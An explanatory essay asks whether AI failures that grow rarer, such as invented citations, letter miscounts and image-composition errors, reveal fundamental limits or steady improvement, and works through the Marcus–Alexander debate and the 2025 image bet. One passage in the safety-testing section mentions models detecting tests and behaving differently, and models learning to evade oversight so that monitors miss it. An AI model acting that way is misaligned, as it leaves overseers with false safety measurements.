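# When an AI failure becomes rarer: evidence of a fundamental limit or of steady improvement?

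## What is the argument about failures that become rarer?

When developers replace an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a newer one, the new system often makes the same kind of mistake as the old one, only less often. Some people conclude that the method behind both systems has a limit, since the mistake persisted, while others conclude that the mistake is disappearing. This disagreement comes up most often over language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

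Invented sources are a familiar case. In April 2023, for *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then searched for every work cited. Of the 222 works that GPT-3.5 cited, 55% did not exist, compared with 18% of the 414 cited by its successor, GPT-4. One can read these figures as steady improvement, since the rate fell by two thirds in one generation, or as a sign of a fundamental limit, since a leading and very expensive model still made up nearly one reference in five. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) later sent the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invent sources, though some models still do. So the optimistic reading has held up fairly well in this case, though two figures may not have been enough to justify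 it in 2023.

### What a language model is and how it improves

A language model is a program that continues text. It consists of a neural network, which has many layers of simple connected units and an adjustable number, called a parameter, that sets the strength of each connection. The network learns rules of grammar and facts of geography through training instead of having programmers write them in. In the first stage, called pre-training, it predicts what comes next in an immense amount of text, much of it from the internet. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that a similar prediction would be slightly better. Developers then refine the model with examples of good answers and a scoring system that reinforces the outputs they want.

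This partly explains the invented references. Pre-training favours text that resembles the training text, and a reference to a made-up article with a plausible title and a real journal resembles it fairly well. Only 2% of the made-up articles in Walters and Wilder's sample were attributed to made-up journals. False information that a model presents as fact is generally called hallucination.

Scaling means making a model better by adding parameters, data and computing power without changing its design. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the training datasets about two and a half times a year. Developers rarely rely on scaling alone. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the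 final answer, and many can search the web. If a model stops inventing sources because it now looks each one up, users are better off, but we learn little about what scaling alone would have done. The arguments below are about scaling, and it is not always clear which changes count as scaling.

### Failures, failure modes and failure rates

A failure is one wrong answer, while a failure mode is a recognisable kind of mistake, such as inventing a source or miscounting letters. The difference matters because developers can fix one without fixing the other.

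A model can stop failing on a well-known example and still have the same failure mode, as letter counting shows. In 2024, people often embarrassed chatbots by asking how many r's are in "strawberry". *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. In April 2026, the ChatGPT app's official account announced that the app could now answer the strawberry question, and users switched to "cranberry". When TechRadar tried both words for *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass …* (2026), the app gave the right answer for "strawberry" but counted two r's in "cranberry", which has three.

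TechRadar guessed that somebody had hard-coded the answer for particular words. A handful of questions cannot establish that, and training data could produce the same result without deliberate hard-coding. Inputs are in-distribution if they resemble a system's training data and out-of-distribution if they do not. The strawberry question had circulated online for two years, so newer training data very probably contained both the question and its answer. Cranberry is just as ordinary a word, but far fewer people had asked how many r's it has. With training sets this large, the boundary is blurry, and outsiders who cannot inspect the data usually have to guess which side a question falls on.

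A failure rate is the share of attempts, on a stated set of inputs, in which the failure occurs. The rate depends on which inputs are chosen. GPT-4's 18% was an average over everything it cited. It invented 8% of the books and 70% of the book chapters, though the second figure is rough because there were only 23 chapters. Students who wanted more chapters would have seen a higher overall rate.

### The two arguments

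The persistence argument goes from the survival of a failure to a limit of the method:

1. An earlier system failed in a recognisable way.
2. Its successor, a larger system of the same design, still fails in that way, though less often.
3. Therefore the failure reflects a fundamental limit: more data, computing power and training will not remove it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to one of his critics in 2022 with *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He granted that correct answers had become more likely from one model to the next, but still saw "zero qualitative change".

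The conclusion follows only if a real cure would bring the failure rate to zero, so that any remaining failures prove there was no cure. People who make the argument seldom state this premise, and it is hard to accept as a general rule once stated. If scaling removes a failure gradually, the failure rate has to pass through 18% on its way from 55% to zero, and anyone who checks at that point will find that the failure "still occurs".

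The premise is sometimes reasonable. If a pocket calculator gets products wrong because of a faulty circuit, and still gets 18% of them wrong after being repaired, we would say that the repair had failed, because we know how calculators work and expect a correct circuit to be right every time. A defender of the persistence argument therefore needs to give a reason to think that the failure in question is also all-or-nothing. The usual reason is that the system lacks some necessary part. For Marcus, that part is a causal model of the world. In the case of citations, Walters and Wilder quote a medical research team, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who held that the problem is inherent in language models because a program that predicts the next word cannot tell accurate information from false.

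Walters and Wilder doubted that. They replied that if ChatGPT did nothing but predict, we might expect all of its citations to be wrong. This doesn't seem to follow, because a pure predictor could get a famous article's details right just from their recurring in the same order in thousands of reference lists. A mix of correct and incorrect citations is therefore compatible with the fault being inherent or not. The argument that it is inherent depends on a claim about how the system works, and that claim needs its own evidence. The fact that the failure has not yet stopped adds little support.

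The trend argument runs in the other direction:

1. In an earlier system the failure was common.
2. In its successor the failure is rarer, and earlier complaints about such systems went the same way.
3. Therefore the failure will go away as developers carry on.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this argument in *My Bet*, the Astral Codex Ten post to which Marcus was replying. Alexander acknowledged the premise it needs, saying he could only "hope that the future vaguely resembles the past".

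That premise assumes that the decline will continue and that it will not level off above zero. The two citation figures that Walters and Wilder measured, 55% and 18%, are consistent with both possibilities. Perhaps each generation cuts the rate to about a third of what it was, which gives 55%, 18%, 6%, 2%, and soon a number too small to notice. Or perhaps the rate has a floor of 5%, and each generation removes about three quarters of whatever lies above it, which gives 55%, 18%, 8%, 6%, and then 5% indefinitely.

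Sometimes the decline does not continue. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. The rate of hallucinated citations fell considerably between GPT-3.5 and the early GPT-4o models, then rose again, to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Free versions are not a company's strongest models, so this is better evidence about a product line than about what the method can achieve, but it is still a reason not to assume that a falling failure rate will keep falling.

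The trend argument's missing premise is the easier of the two to support. A long record of failures that became rarer and then vanished would make it more likely that the next one will vanish too, though the record would also have to include the failures that did not vanish. Such a record could not support the other premise, that a real cure works all at once.

### Three questions that people run together

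Much of the heat in these disputes comes from treating three questions as one:

- Will the failure disappear?
- Does the system work in the way we hoped?
- Is it reliable enough to use?

Later measurements can settle whether the failure will disappear, because that is a forecast about a rate. Whether the system works in the way we hoped is a question about what goes on inside it, such as whether the model keeps track of which books exist or only produces strings that look like references. A failure can disappear without the system working in the way we hoped. Alexander gives the example of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, which will greet you afresh if you type "Hello" an hour into a conversation. A programmer could fix that, and nobody would think the program had come any closer to real intelligence. Conversely, an accountant who understands addition perfectly will still get a sum wrong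 now and then, even after forty years of practice.

This is why Marcus could predict that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt without conceding his claim, which was about the model's inner workings. Alexander said that the improvements he had found did not show Marcus to be wrong. Evidence that would have settled the forecast about error rates still left them free to disagree about those inner workings.

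Whether a system is reliable enough depends on its use, how much harm an error would do and who would otherwise do the job. In Economist Writing Every Day's *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, a co-author of an early study of the problem expected a quick fix for ChatGPT's fake references but not for hallucination in general. The co-author thought the error rate might still fall far enough to matter less than ordinary human error. On that view, a system can be worth using even if it never stops making a certain kind of error.

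Courts are a harder case because a rate of false citations far below that of 2023 is still too high for legal filings. The documents in Liu and colleagues' experiment contained about ten citations each on average. If each citation had a 6.57% chance of being false, independently of the others, about half of such documents would contain at least one false citation. Real errors probably cluster, so fewer documents would contain any, but those that did would contain more. A judge would still have to check every document. Liu and colleagues, drawing partly on other people's tracking, had already identified more than 1,000 court filings with hallucinated citations.

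### Why the answer matters

The most obvious reason the question matters is money. After listing GPT-2's mistakes in 2020, Marcus wrote that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. AI companies have instead announced more than $100 billion of investment in data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expecting larger training runs and wider use to pay off. If failures such as invented sources fade with scale, researchers trying to fix them by replacing the whole design are working on a problem that would have gone away anyway. But companies will keep spending money on more capable systems with the same fault if it doesn't fade with scale.

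Forecasts of AI progress depend on the same point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In the scenario most pessimistic about capabilities, existing methods run into fundamental limits after 2025 and AI systems still hallucinate in 2030. The analogy given is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. In a more optimistic scenario, AI systems complete many professional tasks that would take a person a month. The first half of 2026 did not look like a general stall. By June, as Yank-Jacobs observed, models were solving historic mathematical problems, while ChatGPT still miscounted the n's in the days of the week. A particular failure can evidently persist while AI improves rapidly overall, so a forecaster has to ask which failures would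 hold back other progress.

The question is most uncomfortable in safety testing. Suppose a developer tests a new model for some dangerous behaviour and sees it in one trial in ten thousand, where the previous model showed it in one in a hundred. This could be a real decline, or the test questions, or very similar ones, could have been in the training data, as with strawberry. Unlike with letter counting, models now sometimes identify a prompt as a test, and they can behave differently when they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results before release are a poor guide to behaviour in use. Even if the measured rate is accurate, one in ten thousand comes to a thousand occurrences in every ten million requests. In early results, penalising models for evading oversight reduced the evasion without eliminating it. Such penalties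 can also teach a model to produce outputs that the monitors miss, in which case the measured rate falls because the test no longer detects the behaviour.

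## What did Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander disagree about?

Marcus and Alexander argued for about a week in June 2022. The argument grew out of a dispute over AI-generated images. OpenAI had recently released DALL-E 2, a program that makes images from written descriptions. Alexander tried to design stained glass windows with it, found that it muddled his instructions, and guessed that a few months of research would fix most of the problems. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. Vitor believed that DALL-E 2 got scenes wrong because it had no internal model of the world, and that a real fix would be about as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence. Alexander defended his guess with evidence from language models, most of which came from Marcus.

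### The retest

In January 2020, Marcus published a list of simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 completed badly. Given four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 put the total at 24 cookies. It also wrote that someone who grew up on the Greek island of Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. Alexander gave nine of these prompts, word for word, to the latest version of GPT-3 for his Astral Codex Ten post. He also tried a similar prompt for each one in case OpenAI had patched the published ones. GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is.

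Part of that range comes from answers that Alexander thought Marcus was wrong to call mistakes. For example, GPT-3 described a person from Trenton, New Jersey, as speaking fluent Spanish. Americans don't normally tell each other that they are fluent in English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess for how such a sentence would continue. When Alexander reworded the prompt to be about a person's first language, GPT-3 completed it with "English".

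He then gave the newer version six prompts from a critique of the original GPT-3 that Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had published in August 2020. In one, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and the original GPT-3 had continued the story with "You are now dead." The newer version got four of the six right. Alexander gave it half a mark for a fifth, about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, for a total of 4.5 out of six. He inferred that within a year or two the next model usually fixed the flaws Marcus found, and he expected the same for DALL-E's flaws.

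Marcus agreed that the models had improved. By "zero qualitative change" he meant that the cause of their errors was the same. He argued that larger models can match more patterns because they have absorbed more and longer sequences of words, but that they still have no model of the physical and social world those words describe. He thought it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make the next model fail. He cared less about whether a particular prompt still failed than about whether the same kinds of failure were still easy to produce. He offered to bet that with free access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

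Alexander turned the bet down because he also expected them to find many failures. So the two men made nearly the same forecast, that the next model would be better but would still make mistakes.

### Do the mistakes show that something is missing?

Alexander's second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, questioned whether a model's mistakes show that it lacks a necessary part. GPT-2 had about one billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, but called this the "irresponsible" answer because nobody knows how to make the comparison. On those numbers, a network 100,000 times smaller than a brain could reason a little, and one 1,000 times smaller could reason noticeably better. Alexander couldn't see how this progression showed that a still larger network would fail. It doesn't show that one would succeed either, but he claimed only that Marcus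 had not ruled success out.

Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old he knew, who got 73% right against 63% for GPT-3. Nobody thinks five-year-olds lack a part of the brain that arrives later; they reason the way adults do, but less well. He also cited interviews in which the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told Uzbek peasants that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that a certain place always has snow. When asked what colour the bears there were, one man replied that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. Scott Alexander concluded that people are not born with a faculty for logic. They start with pattern-matching, and with enough brainpower and schooling some of the patterns become deep enough to count as a model of the world. He thought a larger network might develop such a model in the same way, though he put his confidence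 in this theory at close to 50-50.

One child is a very small sample, and similar totals don't show that the child and GPT-3 got the same questions wrong. Marcus raised a different objection in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, replying that human errors are beside the point. He argued that although people are bad at arithmetic, nobody should be able to claim to have built a general intelligence by showing that the machine gets its sums wrong. The aim, in his view, is a system that does better than people where people are weak.

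This is a good answer to anyone who says that GPT-3's mistakes are acceptable because children make them too, but Alexander argued that if a five-year-old makes such mistakes and later grows out of them, the mistakes alone can't show that GPT-3's successors will keep making them. Marcus could say that a child is born with mental structure that GPT-3 lacks, which would fit his criticism of blank-slate theories of learning. But then his case depends on that claim, and the list of wrong answers adds little to it.

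Marcus also objected that Alexander had portrayed him as treating the failures as proof. He regarded them as evidence that researchers should look at alternatives, given how much money had already gone into scaling. Their odds were closer than the tone of their posts suggests. Marcus put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, and Alexander's figures implied 60%. They were further apart on whether the shift would involve symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules and stored propositions like those in conventional programs. Marcus said 80%, and Alexander's figures implied 34%. Marcus accepted bets on both points. He would count it as a paradigm shift if the language model became one component of a larger system with, for example, a memory for symbolic statements. By that definition, it is debatable whether the shift has already happened, since many chatbots now keep notes and run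 their own programs.

### What is wrong with retesting old failures?

Alexander retested only prompts that the older models had failed, so his test could detect improvement but not backsliding, as Davis noticed at once. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) therefore tested the newer version on their whole 2020 collection, including the prompts that GPT-3 had originally got right. By their strict marking, the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, and some answers had got worse. Given a prompt in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, the 2020 model had correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five.

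Davis and Marcus did see another kind of progress: the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers, and its errors were subtler. The second round had only 80 prompts, so the five-point rise is compatible with anything from a slight decline to a 15-point improvement. They had also written the prompts to be hard and left out those that a game running on GPT-3 had handled well, so neither figure measures how often GPT-3 went wrong in ordinary use.

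Their rerun included Alexander's six prompts, and they counted three successes where Alexander had counted four and a half. On the grape juice prompt, the model happened to give them a worse answer than it had given him. On the bathing suit prompt, the answer was nearly the same, except for a suggestion that a court might allow bathing suits in hot weather, and they marked it as a failure.

This chance variation creates another problem for the retest. Suppose a model gets every prompt right half the time, at random, and never improves. Someone who collects its failures and tries them again a year later will find about half of them "fixed". Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If you pick results that were bad partly through bad luck, the next results will usually be better, because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

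How much this matters depends on how much luck there was. If a model always fails certain prompts and always passes the others, it will fail all the same prompts again on a retest unless it has really improved. The truth is probably somewhere between that and pure luck. If *p*, the model's chance of getting a particular prompt right, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts, an unchanged model will on average get one third of its old failures right on a second attempt. That share is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/6, divided by the average of 1 − *p*, which is 1/2.

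On that assumption, Alexander should have expected about two of his six GPT-3 prompts to succeed even if the models had not improved, with about a one in ten chance of four or more succeeding. His score of 4.5 out of six is therefore some evidence of progress, but much weaker evidence than it first appears. The nine GPT-2 prompts are probably better evidence, because GPT-2 was a far weaker model and fewer of its failures could have been bad luck.

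### The bet on five pictures

Alexander's bet with Vitor avoided some of these problems by fixing the test three years ahead. They put $100 on five scenes:

- a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
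- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Each scene also had a set style, such as stained glass or pixel art. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator available would make ten pictures of each scene. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, one of the ten was right in every detail. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern would settle any disagreement.

The scenes test compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a sentence specifies. DALL-E 2 usually included the astronaut, the fox and the lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The table gives the scores Alexander listed for the whole period in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

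| Date | Image generator | Scenes right, out of five | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | about 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

The September 2022 score caused the most trouble. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Imagen had already succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen would not generate pictures of people, so he had replaced them with robots. Surge AI, which pays people to evaluate AI output, then showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The ten split evenly on whether the best llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked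 like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, and the bet continued.

Scoring the pictures was still subjective two years later. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander would have given it about three. By June 2025 there was much less to argue about. Gwern had to decide whether a basketball in a yellowish picture counted as red, and ruled that it did. Vitor conceded, but also complained about the premature announcement and the slight change of terms, as Alexander reported in *Open Thread 390*.

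The rules were lenient, as Vitor realised soon after agreeing to them. An image generator that gets each scene right only one time in ten has about a 65% chance of producing at least one good picture of a given scene in ten attempts. Its chance of managing three or more of the five scenes, and so winning Alexander the bet, is about 77%. ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right on the first attempt. Alexander came to think that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which were "getting some of them right by coincidence".

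Alexander also reported that 4o couldn't quite fulfill his request for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under one arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared this to a person trying to keep all of a long instruction in mind after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away when image generators could plan a picture, draw part of it and check it against the prompt, though he admitted he couldn't prove this. Developers might have to add some of those skills by hand.

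### Marcus's answer in 2025

Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* he rejected the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer can always create extra training examples for a known problem. Even if neither happened, success on some prompts does not amount to mastery of the skill they were meant to test.

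Marcus also had new counterexamples. One was a prompt for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. ChatGPT 4o got it wrong four times in a row. On the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus said he had found half a dozen such cases in under an hour. He blamed limits built into language models, and predicted that people would still find such cases easily at the end of 2027.

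Alexander responded to the concern that the prompts were public by saying that 4o could also draw other scenes of about the same difficulty. That makes it unlikely that 4o succeeded simply by memorising the five prompts. But it doesn't address Marcus's point about mastery, because Marcus's stage scene and Alexander's own fox both had more details to get right than the scenes in the bet.

Davis (2025) gave better evidence of improvement in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, which reported results on the day that Alexander announced his win. Davis retested 17 old image prompts, including the ones that ChatGPT had previously got right, such as a deer with two heads, so that any backsliding would show. ChatGPT had three attempts at each prompt, and Davis pointed out its mistakes between attempts. It failed 11 of the 17 in November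 2024 and four in July 2025. The prompts were public and Davis had written them to be awkward, but the improvement was large and the test did not have the flaw that he had found in Alexander's.

### How do the image generators of 2026 do?

Marcus's best-known picture prompt asks for a horse riding an astronaut, which is hard because nearly every picture of a horse and a rider has the horse underneath. In June 2025, Google's Imagen 4 still failed it four times out of four, Marcus reported in *Image generation*. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture in which ChatGPT Images 2.0 had drawn a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The original prompt was famous by then, so this is better evidence about that prompt than about odd requests in general. Keleher tried a more obscure prompt in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, asking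 for a spider without its left front leg. The same generator removed the wrong leg, while earlier generators had not removed any.

Marcus had also asked for a watch showing 3:20 and complained that image generators could draw hardly any time except 10:10, the usual time in advertisements. Cazzaniga (2026) tested this in *It's Always 10:10* by asking twenty current models for pictures of three clocks, each showing a different time. The models got all three right in 34% of their pictures, and in 75% when Cazzaniga also supplied a drawing of a correctly set dial. Many of these models can evidently draw the hands in unusual positions but often fail to work out those positions from a written time.

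Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) ran the broadest test of late 2026, *GenOlympiad*, using 801 prompts designed to be as hard as possible. Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator they tried, satisfied every requirement in 23.9% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, the developers' version of the generator that won Alexander his bet, scored 5.2%, and its successor GPT-Image-2.5 14.9%. The prompts most like the horse and the astronaut are those that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it has lost. On these, OpenAI's score rose from 7.0% to 23.0%.

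Hu and colleagues also had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew them. This raised the overall score from 14.9% to 33.0%, though it hardly helped with three-dimensional layouts. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5% by writing a program that drew the picture. Both results fit Alexander's guess that the image generators needed help with planning. But a language model that writes code to place each object is also fairly close to the mixture of neural networks and symbols that Marcus had been recommending.

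With a year to go, Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027 looks likely to come true. It is also very safe, because it gives no failure rate. If an image generator failed on one prompt in fifty, someone who tried a new prompt every minute for an hour would have a 70% chance of finding a failure. People could reasonably call that easy, even though the generator would be much better than the ones Marcus tested in 2025.

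### What could the bet have settled?

The bet was a fair test of Vitor's belief. If drawing these scenes correctly had required solving the whole of AI, no image generator should have managed it by June 2025, but one did. Alexander also took a risk, because a score of zero or one after three years of rapid progress elsewhere would have been strong evidence against his view.

Marcus stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought image generators could memorise anything and developers could patch any known problem. A win for Alexander was therefore almost as likely if Marcus was right as if Alexander was, so it is weak evidence for Alexander's view.

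The bet also could not show whether scaling was responsible, because its terms allowed an image generator of any design. In 2022 Alexander had credited Imagen's results to "simple scaling and normal progress", but normal progress includes new designs, and he and Marcus disagreed about whether those were necessary. To test that, they would have needed new prompts written after the model's release, a count of failures instead of the best of ten, and an agreed list of the changes that count as more of the same. Marcus once said he would post a video admitting that he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was just like GPT-3, only bigger, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. No company is likely to build that model, since developers change the design whenever they think it will help.

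## What can "a fundamental limit" mean?

People who call a failure fundamental can mean different things. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, use the word for failures that are usually intrinsic to a model's architecture, the design of its network. But they also apply it to biases picked up from the training text or from the people who rate the model's answers. Better text or different raters might remove those biases without changing the network. It helps to separate six meanings, because a falling failure rate rules out only one of them.

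### Six kinds of limit

The strongest kind of fundamental limit is a proof that no system can do better than guessing. For example, no system can predict fair coin tosses with fewer than 50% errors in the long run. If someone proved that language models can't beat guessing on some other task, a failure rate well below that of guessing would show that the proof didn't apply to the models tested or that the test was faulty.

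Most impossibility proofs are weaker, because they show only that a system must fail somewhere. The best known is the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program it might receive, whether that program will eventually stop. Yet Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, gave a method that settles the question for nearly all programs. Their method applies to a Turing machine, a simplified computer that moves step by step along a tape, in a version that breaks off if it runs over the tape's left end. As programs get longer, the share that soon run over that end approaches 100%, and a short simulation finds them. The method doesn't work if the tape has no left end. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) also shows that for some undecidable problems, the hard cases are more than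 a negligible share of inputs.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar pair of results about language models. For some possible set of correct answers, every language model gives false answers to infinitely many prompts. With enough good training data, the probability of a false answer can still be made as close to zero as anyone likes. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of prompts can come up very rarely. A model that failed only on prompts longer than a billion characters would fail on infinitely many of them, and no user would notice. However, the second result may require more data than anyone could collect.

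A floor is different, because the failures are common enough to matter. Suppose that 2% of the handwritten digits on a pile of forms could equally well be a 1 or a 7. The best possible digit reader will get about half of those wrong, so its failure rate can't go below about 1%. The failure rates of earlier readers could still fall from 16% to 2%. That improvement shows only that the floor is no higher than 2%, and estimating where it lies is a statistical problem. The floor also depends on the inputs. If the digits belong to a postcode, a system that can also read the name of the town will have a lower floor.

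A failure may also keep getting rarer, but only with more computing power than anyone can obtain. Suppose the failure rate starts at 16% and each halving takes ten times as much computing power. The rate is then 16% × *C*^−0.3, where *C* is the factor by which computing power has grown. Reaching 1% takes 10,000 times as much computing power, and reaching 0.01% takes about 40 billion times as much. If computing power could keep growing fivefold a year, as it has in recent years, reaching 1% would take about six years and reaching 0.01% about fifteen. A developer who needs 0.01% therefore faces a limit even though the rate has no floor, and a training method that needed less computing power would move that limit.

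A system may also get the right answers through something other than the ability they are supposed to show. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. Guessing would score 50%. One network that learned from photographs scored 100% on photographs of new objects but 50% on pairs of bare outlines. It had apparently learned to compare colour and texture, which the outlines lack. When the same network learned from outlines instead, it typically scored above 96% on photographs, outlines and two other kinds of picture. The network trained on photographs already had a failure rate of zero on them, and that figure gave no sign that it couldn't compare shapes.

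Finally, a limit may come from one way of training a network rather than from the network's design. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre found that nine convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, did little better than chance at the same-different task. On one version, the best network was still at chance after a million examples, and the researchers wrote of a "fundamental inability". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone cited this as a difference between people and machines that seemed deep, though he allowed that another test might overturn that conclusion.

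Tartaglini and colleagues found the same failure in a convolutional network trained from scratch. But when a network of the same design had first learned to match pictures with captions, it scored 97.7% on new outlines. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reached a similar result with meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. The networks of 2018 couldn't do the task, but it was a mistake to blame their design.

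The table gives made-up failure rates for five successive models under each kind of limit.

| Kind of limit | Failure rates, in % |
|---|---|
| Proof that nothing beats guessing | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Proof of failure on some rare inputs | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| Floor of 1% | 16, 8.5, 4.8, 2.9, 1.9 |
| Rising cost | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, with each model costing ten times as much as the last |
| Wrong mechanism | 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 on familiar inputs, and 50 throughout on unfamiliar ones |
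| Limit of a training recipe | 16, 12, 11, 11, then 1 with a new recipe |

A falling failure rate rules out only the first row. In four of the other rows, the rate falls by about half from the first model to the second, as it might if the failure were going away. Telling these cases apart requires other information, such as what each model cost and how it performed on unfamiliar inputs. When Marcus wrote that he saw no qualitative change from one language model to the next, he was claiming that the models used the wrong mechanism, so it is unsurprising that better scores on similar prompts did not persuade him.

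### Right answers from a lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of the wrong mechanism. He was arguing against the idea, which grew out of Alan Turing's test, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, a very simple machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with that sentence and types out the next line. When the person answers, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

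This machine never gives a foolish reply during an hour of conversation, so its failure rate is zero. Block concluded that it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of everything clever it says. If he is right, a failure rate alone can't prove that a system has the ability in question.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself put the number of conversations at 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because his opponents were defining intelligence and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

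For real systems, though, the number matters. Block's estimate assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words. GPT-3 had about 10^11 parameters, so it couldn't have stored a separate reply even to every possible opening sentence. A model of that size that handles a wide range of new sentences must be using a method that needs less storage than looking them up. It could still be using shortcuts, like the network that compared textures. Block suggested that a smaller table and "a bag of tricks" might do as well as most people, who misread things and get bored.

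### What would count as a difference in kind?

Alexander thinks AI systems differ from people in degree and not in kind, because he regards understanding as deep pattern-matching. One difficulty he acknowledged is that a clever person can follow an arbitrarily complicated description of a picture, while a system that only gets better at matching patterns might never be able to. To decide whether that would be a difference in kind, people look for a different mechanism, a sudden jump, a failure that persists despite more of the same, or success that continues when irrelevant details change, but any of these signs can be misleading.

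A different mechanism is the most direct evidence of a fundamental limit. A program that looks up sums differs in kind from one that works them out, even if both get 1% of them wrong. But a mechanism unlike ours can still give a system the real ability, provided it is general. Block asks us to imagine Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. It would be chauvinism to conclude that they are not intelligent. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make the point about addition: a language model can add if its method works for new numbers, however unfamiliar that method is, but not if it relies on a giant table of memorised sums.

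A network can also contain more than one mechanism at once. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks that learned a kind of clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. These networks first memorised answers and then developed a general method, but the memorised answers interfered with it, so scores on new sums stayed low until those answers had gone. Anyone who used the sudden jump in scores to date the change in mechanism would have dated it too late.

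The choice of test can also produce jumps. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size they abruptly fail. Networks got worse gradually on the same pieces, and Ullman and colleagues inferred that human vision works fundamentally differently. But those pieces had come from experiments on people, as Firestone explains, and when Funke and colleagues used pieces that suited the networks, the networks failed abruptly too.

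A failure that persists despite more training data can look like a fundamental limit, and the same-different task misled people in this way. A network performed no better than chance after a million examples, but training on captioned pictures then made the task learnable. Whether the captions were more of the same depends partly on how we describe them, since they were more data but of a different kind. Steady improvement doesn't rule out a fundamental limit either. Block's machine improves with every conversation the programmers add but never gets closer to thinking.

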